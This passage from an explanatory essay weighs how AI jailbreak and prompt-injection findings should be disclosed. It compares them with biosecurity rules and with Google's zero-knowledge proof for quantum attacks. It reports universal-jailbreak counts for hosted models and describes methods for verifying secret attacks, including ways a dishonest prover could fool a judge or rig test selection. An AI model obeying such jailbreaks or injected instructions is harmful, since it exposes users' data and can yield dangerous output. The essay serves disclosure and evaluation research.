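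IBBIS is not quite the neutral third party that Keim wanted, because Tessa Alexanian, one of the paper's authors, works there. A critic would have to ask an author's employer for the evidence. The authors also made none of the redesigned proteins, which kept the test safe but left the size of the danger uncertain. They measured which designs the software missed, but they had to predict which of those would be harmful. Jailbreak researchers have a similar problem when nobody has checked whether a model's instructions work.

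### How US policy moved from publication to funding

On 29 March 2012, the day the NSABB began its second review of the bird flu papers, the US government issued its first policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning research that others could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Under the policy, federal agencies had to look for such risks in the projects they funded or were considering funding. Almost every later measure has applied at that stage or earlier.

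| Date | Measure | Where it intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | First dual-use policy | Federal agencies review current and proposed projects |
| September 2014 | Policy for research institutions, in effect a year later | Universities and other institutions review their own projects |
| October 2014 | Pause on some gain-of-function research | The government stops paying for selected work |
| 2017 | Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens, after which NIH ended the pause | The health department reviews certain proposals before funding them |
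| May 2024 | One policy combining the earlier rules, due to take effect in May 2025 | Institutions and agencies review a wider range of proposals |
| July 2026 | Current policy | The government bans funding for the most dangerous work, and an independent body reviews doubtful cases |

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. The 2014 pause affected 18 projects, seven of which soon received exemptions. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) links the overhaul to the COVID-19 pandemic and to concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. The government planned to apply the new rules from 6 May 2025, but a day earlier President Trump signed an executive order calling for a stricter policy within 120 days. In September, Reason (2025) noted that the deadline had passed without one. The replacement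 arrived ten months later.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that could cause serious harm and have any of seven results. These include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating one that has died out. The ban would probably cover both bird flu projects. If a project might have such a result but its researchers don't expect it to, an independent body must review the proposal before an agency can fund it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

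By comparison, the policy requires very little of journals. Editors "could consider" a stricter review of papers on potentially dangerous work. The main controls on publication are now part of the grant process. Before receiving money, researchers may have to agree to a plan for managing sensitive information, which can include warning a journal before they submit a paper. Reviewers must also consider informational risks, so an agency could in principle turn down a project because publishing its results would be dangerous.

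Early review avoids the worst problem of 2012, when officials tried to contain knowledge that already existed. But reviewers have to predict what an experiment will find, and some discoveries don't come from planned experiments. The botulinum strain, for example, came from a sick baby, which no funding committee could have predicted. The policy also covers only institutions that take federal money, although officials are considering how to reach privately funded research.

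The policy largely exempts computational work. Researchers may use software to design new biological agents, unless the project involves a country or organisation on a restricted list. The ban and the review apply if they then propose to make what they have designed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy creates a group to monitor developments in AI and biology but does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. A study like the Microsoft one could therefore go ahead with federal money, and the authors and the journal would still decide how to handle its data.

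The policy is hard to interpret in places. One passage allows potentially dangerous projects after an independent review, while another says the required safety plan "is not a plan on how to allow" such projects. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. He gave the 2024 rules an A minus but told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the public would learn too little about the research under review. The 2026 policy does require the independent body to publish a yearly report on its recommendations, with sensitive information removed.

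NIH announced the policy on 28 July. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects the agency had already flagged would stay paused until it issued detailed guidance, due within 120 days. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of scientists' reactions, puts their number at 40. About half concern tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly, and some of the others are antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen.

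### The dispute over gain-of-function research

Supporters of this research say it helps them recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, choose strains for vaccines and prepare treatments before an outbreak. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, warns that the new ban will make it harder to respond to infectious disease. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should fund safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. In 2014, a group called Scientists for Science similarly argued that laboratories could do such work safely and that understanding disease depended on it.

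The critics mainly fear an accident. Lipsitch helped found the Cambridge Working Group in 2014 after a series of mistakes in US government laboratories. Staff had risked exposure to live anthrax, someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox, and one laboratory had sent another a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. The group wanted researchers to use safer methods where possible, and to halt work on potential pandemic pathogens until someone had objectively measured the risks and benefits. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, went further in 2025, saying that this research "does not protect us from pandemics".

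Much of the disagreement is about whether laboratory results predict what viruses do in nature. If they do, health officials can use a list of dangerous mutations to decide which wild strains to worry about. If viruses usually evolve in other ways, as the NSABB's minority suspected, the research has less benefit but the same risk of an accident. It is also unclear how likely an accident is. Supporters regard the 2014 failures as exceptions to a good safety record, while critics think even a rare escape would be intolerable if it could start a pandemic.

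Withholding a paper does not prevent a lab accident, because by then the experiment is over and the lab already has the virus. Critics who fear an escape therefore have good reason to prefer controls on funding rather than on publication.

### How far the comparison with AI attacks holds

That reasoning mostly doesn't apply to language models. A researcher who tests a jailbreak in a private account creates nothing that can escape and infect people, and the danger comes almost entirely from what others learn. Funding review would also miss much of the work, because finding a jailbreak can cost very little and independent researchers don't need a grant.

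Copying a published attack is also far easier than copying Fouchier's experiment. Someone who read his full methods would still have needed the virus, a suitable laboratory and years of training, whereas anyone with an account on the chatbot can use a working jailbreak prompt. This is an argument for withholding prompts more readily than biologists withheld methods.

Someone who copies a jailbreak that yields weapons instructions, though, still needs materials, equipment and skill to turn the answer into a weapon. A prompt injection that makes an assistant forward private email requires no further step, so a reader who copies it can do the full harm immediately.

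Jailbreaks are easy to test, which also helps honest researchers. The CDC waited two years for a bacterial strain, but a second team could test a jailbreak within hours of receiving the prompt, without a freezer or shipping permit. If a withheld AI attack goes untested by others for a year, the cause is almost certainly the rules on access, which are easier to change than biological constraints.

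Restricted access can work better when fewer people could use or rediscover the finding. Few laboratories could have repeated the bird flu experiments, so officials might in principle have listed them. Millions of people use chatbots, and a determined amateur may hit on the same wording that a researcher is keeping secret, so a simple jailbreak will probably stay secret for less time than a difficult experiment. Deciding who deserves access is also harder for jailbreaks, because a capable tester may have no institution, professional licence or publication record. The US rules for dangerous agents, which let the CDC receive the botulinum strain, rely on registered laboratories, but no similar register exists for people who test language models.

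AI attacks differ from one another in how easily the flaws they exploit can be fixed, as much as they differ from biological hazards. A jailbreak of a hosted model can be fixed, like the DNA-screening flaw, so early notice and delayed release make sense for both. An open-weight model is harder to fix, more like a published gene sequence, and a rule like the botulinum plan, which tied release to a treatment, might keep its jailbreaks secret forever. With a fixed review date, such as the one Keim suggested, someone would at least have to reconsider the secrecy as conditions changed.

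The possible harms also differ in size and in whether they can be undone. A new flu strain could circulate for years, and no one could recall it. Most jailbreaks lead to nothing comparable. An offensive reply can be deleted, and a company can often block an account or undo a mistaken purchase, but no one can reverse a data theft or a successful weapons attack. Biology's strictest precautions suit the small set of AI attacks that could contribute to mass casualties. Applying them to ordinary jailbreaks would bring the same drawbacks as in the botulinum case, even though the danger is much smaller.

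In both older biology cases, experts also revised their view of the danger after seeing more evidence. The bird flu board changed its advice once the researchers had clarified their data, and the botulinum toxin lost its special status when outsiders tested it. The same could easily happen with jailbreaks, because automated judges often mistake useless answers for harmful ones. If a severity claim is used to justify secrecy, outsiders need to test it early, while the details are still secret, so the test has to be arranged before the paper is written.

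## How can outsiders verify an attack that stays secret?

Researchers who keep an attack secret can give outsiders some evidence that it works. The easiest method is to publish a fingerprint of the prompt, but this proves very little. Researchers can also open their records to approved readers, run the attack in front of an auditor, or let another team run it. The most ambitious method is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check a claim about a secret without learning the secret. Google published such a proof in March 2026 for a quantum attack on widely used cryptography, and about two weeks later a security firm faked a proof of a better result.

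### Commitments

A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A researcher who publishes the hash of a jailbreak prompt has therefore committed to that exact prompt. Anyone who later receives the prompt can hash it and check that the result matches the published one.

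A match proves that the text existed when the hash appeared and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the prompt works, because any text can be hashed. Commitments are still useful for settling who found an attack first. They also let a reviewer confirm that the prompt in a confidential file is the one the authors had when they published, not an improved version.

If a prompt is short, an attacker could uncover it by hashing millions of likely wordings and looking for a match. Authors can prevent this by adding a long random string to the prompt before they hash it. Dishonest authors could publish hundreds of hashes and later reveal only the prompt that worked.

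Anthropic uses commitments for the flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, its public ledger held 7,349 hashes, one for each finding that Anthropic had reported or planned to report. At first, an entry shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity after it tells the software's maintainers about the flaw, then adds the project's name and the type of bug when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the hash stays on the list with a label, so readers can count the withdrawals.

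Anthropic warns that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. A sceptic should therefore go by the date when an outside party, such as a web archive, first saved the entry.

### Controlled access

Someone has to see more than a hash to judge whether an attack works. Under controlled access, authors show the private evidence to approved people under stated conditions, as IBBIS does with the DNA-screening data. The MLCommons benchmark and a leaderboard from FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, both use this method but keep different things private. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven hosted models from four companies with requests about weapons and cyberattacks.

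| | MLCommons benchmark | FAR.AI leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Results anyone can read | An overall grade and Resilience Gap for each model; results for each hazard only as an average over all eight models | The number of universal jailbreaks found for each model and each hazard |
| What stays private | The specific attacks, prompts, code and replies, and the inner workings of the judge | Operational details of the successful jailbreaks |
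| Who can see more | Authorised auditors and trusted researchers | Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers, on request |
| Who has seen more | One member organisation has reviewed the attack code | Frontier companies received the full report before publication |

Maple and colleagues also keep the human labels and scoring records for auditors. The public can read the judge's scoring rules and measured error rates, while auditors can also learn which models make up the judge, what instructions they receive and how the system combines their verdicts. The one review so far is modest evidence because the reviewer belongs to the consortium. Reading the attack code can show that the attacks match their descriptions, but it can't confirm the reported rates.

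MLCommons restricts some results even though they contain no prompts. It withholds a table of which model is weakest on which hazard, because an attacker could use it to choose which model to use. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than the average over all models. But child-safety experts said that results for each model on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to it, and MLCommons expects to publish those in a later version.

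MLCommons adopted a member organisation's suggestion to publish results this sensitive only with margins of error. The current version can't meet that condition for any hazard. The judge's error rate is above the team's target, and the judge gives only a yes or no, so a margin of error would account for chance but not for the judge's mistakes. All the replies for a hazard also come from the same 24 seed prompts.

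The condition protects developers from an unfair ranking, and Maple's team reasons that nobody can take back a result once it is public. But the condition also means the public sees less when the measurements are poor, which is when outside criticism would help most.

FAR.AI published the kind of comparison that MLCommons withholds. In a random search over 1,000 jailbreak variants, Timm's team found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The team called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one hazard area. The type of model tested helps explain the difference in policy, since FAR.AI tested hosted models, which their companies can repair, and MLCommons tested open-weight ones.

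Timm and colleagues give margins of error for their counts and report the judge's errors separately. On 600 replies with human labels, the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If it missed the same share in the main test, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 76%, barely above the threshold. Readers can therefore tell, without seeing the prompts, that the published counts may be too low.

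Under controlled access, approved readers have to trust the authors to hand over complete and genuine records, and everyone else has to trust those readers. Authors can reduce the first problem by publishing a hash of the whole evidence file with the paper, so that readers can detect any later changes. The second problem is harder. FAR.AI, for example, asks applicants for their name, organisation and intended use, and decides who counts as an "established" researcher. The conditions of access should allow readers to publish their verdicts, including unfavourable ones, because the public learns nothing from a check whose result stays private.

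### Blind challenges

Records can be genuine and still flatter an attack, because the authors chose the requests. A blind challenge avoids this by testing the attack on requests that its authors have never seen:

1. The authors publish a hash of the attack, the version of the model and the number of tries they will make at each request.
2. An independent auditor then picks fresh harmful requests.
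3. The authors run the attack on those requests while the auditor watches. The auditor also sends the same requests without the attack, with the same number of tries.
4. The auditor reads the replies and publishes all the results, including failures.

The order is important. Because the hash comes first, the authors can't tailor the attack to the auditor's requests.

Suppose the attack succeeds on 28 of 30 requests. The observed rate is 93%, and the Wilson interval, which FAR.AI also uses, gives the margin of error:

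(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (28/30), n is the number of requests (30), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 79% to 98%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 84% to 102%, and the upper limit is impossible because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

Thirty requests are therefore enough to show that an attack usually works, but not to distinguish an 80% success rate from a 95% one. With 280 successes in 300 requests, the interval would narrow to between 90% and 96%. A test of 30 can still distinguish the attack from the baseline. If the plain requests succeed three times in 30, their interval is about 3% to 26%, far below the attack's.

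The public has to trust the auditor to pick a fair range of requests, keep them secret until the test and judge the replies competently. If the prompt is hidden from the auditor, the authors could cheat by writing a new prompt for each request instead of using the one they committed to. A small program could prevent this by checking the secret prompt against the published hash, inserting the auditor's request, sending the result to the model and showing the auditor only the reply. If the attack is designed to generate a new prompt for every request, the authors should commit to the software that generates the prompts.

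The company hosting a model receives every prompt and could block the attack halfway through the test. The auditor should save each reply with a timestamp, so that a sudden run of refusals is visible.

Prompt injections are easier to test this way because the auditor can choose the user's task and read the result in a dummy account's log.

Blind challenges suit some attacks on cryptography even better. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. If a weakness lets someone break a real key, an outsider could create a new key and ask the companies to break it. Breaking it would be convincing evidence of the weakness and would not reveal the method. But the test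 would reveal which kind of cryptography is weak, which the companies did not disclose in their statement. They also say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public, so they may not be able to break any key in practice.

### Letting another team run the attack

In a blind challenge, the authors still run the attack. A team that receives the attack can also try it on other models, change the settings and look for a simpler explanation of the result.

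Government AI safety institutes are natural candidates to verify attacks that yield weapons instructions, because governments can more easily provide secure computers and specialists who can tell whether the instructions would work. FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper both offer such institutes their unredacted material. An institute could first try to replicate the attack from a written description and open the original prompts only if that failed. Testing the original prompts would then help show whether the claim was wrong or the replication was flawed.

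The public must then trust the institute's skill and independence. The institute may depend on companies for early access to their models, and secrecy rules may prevent it from publishing a disagreement. Its verdict would also need a short public report like a conference committee's, because "We confirmed the attack" is too vague to be much use.

Anthropic's programme for software flaws shows that outside teams can verify secret findings on a large scale. Six security firms reproduce Claude models' findings and judge whether each one is a real bug. By 2 November 2026 they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic pays for this work (it says it "engaged" the firms) and gives priority to the most serious findings, so the rate may not hold for all 37,966 candidates. It had also reported 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without the same independent check. Software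 bugs are also easier to confirm than jailbreaks, because there is no ambiguity about whether a program has crashed.

Another team can avoid some of the danger by running the attack on an open-weight model on its own computers. No company sees the prompt, and the model stays the same for later tests. Success proves that the attack beats that model's safeguards, but the attack could still fail against a hosted model, which may have separate filters and different training.

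Testing the attack on a harmless topic makes the replies safe to publish. The team could, for example, train an open-weight model to refuse questions about cheese-making and count how often the attack gets a recipe. Anyone could then read the replies and check the judge's verdicts. But developers put far more effort into blocking weapons questions than anyone would put into blocking cheese-making questions, so the success rate might be much higher than on the real target. This test is better for checking that a method works at all than for estimating how dangerous it is. The team would still need to protect the prompt, because an attacker could swap the harmless question for a dangerous one.

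### How a zero-knowledge proof works

All the methods described so far require the public to trust somebody who has seen the attack or watched it run. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that trust. It proves that a public checking program accepted a secret input, without revealing the input.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, an April 2026 post from a security firm, explains zero-knowledge proofs with a program that adds two numbers. The prover secretly enters 2 and 3, and the program outputs 5. The proof convinces readers that the prover ran this program and got 5, but they can't tell whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

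Software called a zero-knowledge virtual machine makes such a proof by recording every step of the program's run. It turns the record into mathematical relations that hold only if each step correctly followed from the one before, then compresses them into a short proof that anyone can check. For a secret attack, the program is the test and the input is the attack. Readers can inspect the test's code, and they need to, because the proof shows only that the attack passed that particular test.

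### Google's secret circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and Ethereum transactions and much internet traffic. An ordinary computer can't work out a private key from its public key in any practical time, but a large enough quantum computer could do so using Shor's algorithm. No such machine exists yet. Defenders want to know how large it would have to be, because that affects how soon they must switch to newer cryptography.

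In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls finding a way to carry out this attack with about a tenth of the resources in 2025, while working at Google. He had published similar improvements before, but this time people objected that the details might help attackers more than defenders. The compromise was to publish a zero-knowledge proof.

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, published at the end of March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a key in minutes. Earlier estimates were nearly 20 times higher. The team worried that an unsupported claim could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, so it wanted evidence that strangers could check. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities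 responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that Google had engaged with the US government, and urged other research teams to use the same method.

The proof covers point addition, the step that accounts for most of the attack's computation. The secret input is a quantum circuit, a list of operations that performs this step. The checking program outputs the circuit's hash, which commits the team to that circuit, and generates 9,024 test inputs from the circuit. It simulates the circuit on each input and stops if any answer is wrong. It also checks that the circuit stays within stated limits on the number of qubits and of Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time.

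Generating the tests from the circuit replaces an auditor. The team couldn't simply choose easy inputs, because any change to the circuit would produce different inputs. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with probability at most 0.99^9,024, or about 1 in 2^130. A few errors are acceptable, because a circuit that is wrong 1% of the time makes Shor's algorithm fail at most 1% of the time.

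Readers can calculate how many gates the whole attack needs themselves. It uses 28 point additions, each with table lookups that take another 196,608 gates. For the circuit with fewer qubits, the proof sets a limit of 2.7 million gates per addition, so the limit for the whole attack is 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million. That is within the 90 million that Babbush and colleagues announced.

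The proof reveals a few design choices, but earlier attacks had used the same ones. It also relies on cryptography based on elliptic curves, so anyone with a quantum computer large enough to run the attack could forge the proof. The team calls this "a practical irony" and points out that no such computer exists.

### The forged proof

Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits found a much easier way to forge one. Ryan looked for mistakes in Google's checking program and found two that mattered. The program did not check that every operation in the secret circuit was valid, so a malformed operation could run without adding to the gate count. It also allowed an operation that erases information in a way a real quantum computer can't.

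Ryan's fake circuit used about six million Toffoli gates, but the program counted none. It also appeared to need fewer qubits than either of Google's circuits. Google's original verification code accepted the proof, and nobody could have told from the proof alone that it was fake.

Google fixed the program and noted the repair in the 15 April revision of the paper by Babbush and colleagues. The hashes also changed, although the circuits had not, because the team had first hashed the circuit in the form the program used internally and then switched to hashing the circuit file directly. Checking an old hash requires the old code, so authors who publish a commitment should specify exactly which file they hashed.

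The forgery showed that, until the repair, the proof alone gave sceptics no good reason to believe Google's claims. It didn't show that the claims were false, and Trail of Bits says they were unaffected. The firm says zero-knowledge proofs "redistribute trust" from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof software. Ryan could find the mistakes only because Google had published the checking program and clear instructions for using it.

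### How other researchers matched the circuits

Google kept its circuits secret, but other researchers built similar ones in about two months. In June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) described two circuits that needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher published the design and the code so that others could reproduce the result. According to Gidney, Schrottenloher had combined ideas from the Google team's earlier papers, including one, published four months before the proof, that explained a more compact way to multiply.

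*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later open contest in which more than 100 participants, working with AI agents, posted improved circuits to a public leaderboard that checked them automatically. By 26 July, the best entry's number of qubits multiplied by its number of gates was more than 50% below that of Google's circuit. The contest task was slightly easier than Google's, so Long and colleagues also adapted the entry to the full task. They still warn that differences in how teams count resources rule out a strict comparison. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both this paper and Google's.

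| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | At most 1,175 | At most 2.70 million | Zero-knowledge proof with 9,024 tests |
| Google, fewer gates | At most 1,425 | At most 2.10 million | Zero-knowledge proof with 9,024 tests |
| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | None counted; about 5.98 million used | Accepted by Google's program before the repair |
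| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | About 2.39 million | Public code; 10,000 random tests |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | About 1.86 million | Public code; 10,000 random tests |
| Contest entry, adapted | 1,162 | About 1.68 million | Public code; 99.8% correct on 100,000 random tests |

The open circuits are better evidence that an attack is possible with so few resources than Google's proof is. Schrottenloher and the contest organisers let other people examine how the circuits work, find mistakes and improve them. Google's proof gives only upper limits on the resources needed. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) has to compare its own circuits with those limits because Google still hasn't disclosed the actual figures.

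On 1 June, Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and concluded that zero-knowledge proofs were the wrong strategy: "We should just publish openly." He gave three reasons. Announcing a secret solution attracts attention, and quantum computing is such a small field that the number of people working on the problem could rise a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. And criminals or hostile governments learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details.

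The paper he co-wrote reaches the opposite conclusion, that researchers should stop publishing such details. The case supports his point about how quickly others can catch up, but this secret was unusually easy to work out because the main ideas were already in print. A leak was also fairly safe, because nobody had a machine that could run the attack. His first two reasons apply to jailbreaks as well. However, a jailbreak can be used on the day it leaks, so even a two-month delay might give a company time to block it. Trail of Bits takes a middle position, that a proof is useful for warning people to prepare but doesn't replace publishing the details eventually.

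### Why a jailbreak is harder to prove

A short program can check a point addition because it has one right answer, but a jailbreak has no such answer, so the program would have to include a judge. The proof would then show that a particular judge flagged 28 of 30 replies, even if half of those replies were useless. A dishonest prover could also use a trick like Ryan's and write a secret prompt that makes the model produce nonsense the judge flags as dangerous advice. Nobody else could read the replies to find out.

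The checking program would also have to run the model, which requires its weights. Outside researchers have the weights of open-weight models but not of hosted ones. The company hosting the model could make the proof itself, but the public would then be relying on it to prove that its own product had failed. The company could also digitally sign each reply together with a hash of the prompt, and the researcher could prove facts about the signed replies. This would take much less computation but would still need the company's help.

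Even with open weights, the amount of computation is a serious obstacle. Google's proof covered a run of several billion steps. A model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so a 500-token reply takes about 100 trillion. The prover would have to prove a computation of that size for every request and every try. If the model's outputs are random, the program must also fix the source of randomness in advance. Otherwise the prover could keep running the model and submit only the replies in which the attack worked.

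Google's way of generating tests would not be safe for a small jailbreak test, because authors could rig the selection. Suppose the hash of a secret prompt selects 30 requests from a long public list, and the attack works on half the list. About one selection in 2.3 million would contain at least 28 requests on which the attack succeeds. The authors could try the whole list beforehand, then keep changing the random string they add to the prompt until the hash makes such a selection. A laptop could do this in seconds. Google avoided the problem by requiring success on all of 9,024 tests, which would be very expensive with a language model. An auditor could avoid it with only 30 requests by picking them after seeing the hash.

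Secure hardware could offer an alternative that needs less computation. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read, then sign a statement that identifies the program and its output. Researchers could load the secret prompt, an open-weight model and a public test into the sealed area and publish the signed result. The model would run at close to normal speed, but outsiders would have to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody had broken into the sealed area. For a hosted model, the company would have to load its own weights, and outsiders would need some way to know that its customers were using the same version.

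## Does withholding an attack keep it from being misused?

Withholding an attack prevents misuse only while attackers have no other way to get it. It can also do harm by keeping the details from people who could have built a defense. Which effect is larger depends on the attack, and researchers have measured only some of the factors that determine this.

### When publication helps attackers more

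*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that make a publication more useful to attackers or to defenders. It was a response to the argument over GPT-2, in which both OpenAI and its critics borrowed ideas from software security.

A paper helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge in it and would not have discovered it or learned it elsewhere. It most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The size of this zone depends on what researchers release. Working code extends it to people with little skill, and a jailbreak prompt to almost anyone who can paste text. A general description of a method mainly helps people who could nearly have worked it out themselves.

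Defenders also need to learn something new and be able to use it. An effective fix has to exist and reach everyone at risk at a reasonable cost. Software often meets these conditions. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Software flaws are also fairly easy to find, so attackers may well discover one that a researcher keeps secret. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publishing such flaws is often good for security, at least once the vendor has had time to write the patch.

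Other fields have no equivalent of the software patch. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building with a system that had no master key. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

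Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse is harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits social habits. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People identify each other by voice, and no software update can change that. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They don't consider other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so they aren't arguing for secrecy in general.

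They wrote before chatbot jailbreaks became a research subject, and their account applies differently to different attacks. Prompt injection into a single product is often closest to the software case. A jailbreak of a hosted model comes next, though its fix is less certain. Open-weight models are more like the locks, since each owner would have to replace their own copy.

Authors often defend publishing an attack by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument because if every team reasons this way, every team publishes, and the prediction comes true only because they all believed it. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers instead ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

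### A simple model of delay

A rough calculation shows what withholding can achieve. Suppose publication would add *h* misuses a day until the developer fixes the flaw after *F* days. If the authors withhold the attack, the extra misuses start only when someone else rediscovers it, after *R* days. Then:

misuses averted ≈ h × the shorter of F and R

In an invented example, an attack is misused 10 times a day once attackers know about it, and it is fixed after 90 days. Publishing it at the start would lead to 900 misuses. If it is withheld but attackers rediscover it after 60 days, withholding it prevents 600 of those misuses, and the other 300 happen in the 30 days before the fix.

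The next table shows the results of changing one or two assumptions at a time. For the open-weight model, which nobody can patch, the assumption is that people keep using the vulnerable copies for two years.

| Case, at 10 misuses a day | Misuses if published | Misuses if withheld | Averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix after 90 days, rediscovery after 60 | 900 | 300 | 600 |
| Fix after 90 days, rediscovery after 5 | 900 | 850 | 50 |
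| Fix after 90 days, rediscovery after 200 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Publication speeds up the fix to 30 days; otherwise as in the first row | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Open-weight model, rediscovery after 60 days | 7,300 | 6,700 | 600 |
| Open-weight model, rediscovery after 200 days | 7,300 | 5,300 | 2,000 |

With an open-weight model, the delay ends only when someone else rediscovers the attack. If that happens after 60 days, withholding still averts 600 misuses, but this is 8% of the total instead of two thirds. If the attack is very hard to find, withholding it averts far more misuse than it could for a hosted model, where the fix would soon have ended the misuse anyway. But *h* may also be much smaller, because people who can retrain the model to stop refusing have little need of a jailbreak.

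In the model, attackers start at the full rate on the day the paper appears, the secret doesn't leak, and the fix stops the attack completely. The model also counts every misuse as equally harmful, so it doesn't help much in judging an attack whose danger lies in one catastrophic use. Finally, a rediscovered attack spreads as widely in the model as a published one. In practice, a criminal who finds a jailbreak may keep it private, and another research team may withhold it. In either case, the attack stays secret from most attackers for longer, and withholding it averts more than 600 misuses. That supports Shevlane and Dafoe's point about choosing a rule for the whole field, since *R* depends partly on what other researchers do with the same discovery.

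Treating the two dates as fixed also exaggerates the benefit. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) is about the release of open-weight models rather than attack papers, but the timing problem is similar. In its model, a person may obtain a capability by several independent routes, each with a constant chance of success per day. The rates add up, so the first success comes sooner on average than by any single route. If the fix and the rediscovery also have constant daily chances of happening, and take 90 and 60 days on average, the first of them arrives after 1/(1/90 + 1/60) = 36 days on average. Withholding then averts about 360 misuses instead of 600.

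By the same arithmetic, a crowd of amateurs can find an attack sooner than one expert. If ten amateurs search independently and each would need 600 days on average, the first will succeed after about 60 days.

Commey mainly argues that withholding delays only people who have no other route to the capability. To illustrate, Commey supposes that sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to obtain a substitute for a withheld model, and that ordinary defenders need about 1.43. After one year, a sophisticated attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking the capability, compared with 50% for a defender. In this example, withholding holds back defenders more than sophisticated attackers. It works best against opportunistic attackers with no other route, nearly all of whom would still lack the capability.

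Withholding a jailbreak of a hosted model hurts defenders less than in Commey's example, because researchers can tell the developer privately and the developer does most of the repair. Prompt injection is harder to handle privately, because many companies may have built assistants with the same weakness and a researcher is unlikely to know of them all.

### How quickly others find or rebuild an attack

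Researchers sometimes rediscover a secret result quickly. Another group published the same model-stealing attack as Carlini a week after he did, and outside researchers matched Google's secret quantum circuits in about two months. But such cases make rediscovery look faster than it usually is, because there is no record of the secrets that nobody rediscovers.

The cost of finding a new jailbreak is a less selective measure. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI estimated in July 2026 that finding one universal jailbreak by random search would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could estimate only a minimum cost for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the search had found no universal jailbreak for either. The estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's testing tools, so Timm's team considers them a guide to which models are harder to break, not a price any attacker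 would pay.

Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. When one experienced red-teamer chose 500 variants by hand, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% in the random search. None of the 500 was a universal jailbreak for the other two models. Timm's team did not test methods that adapt to a model's replies, so a determined attacker might still break those two models.

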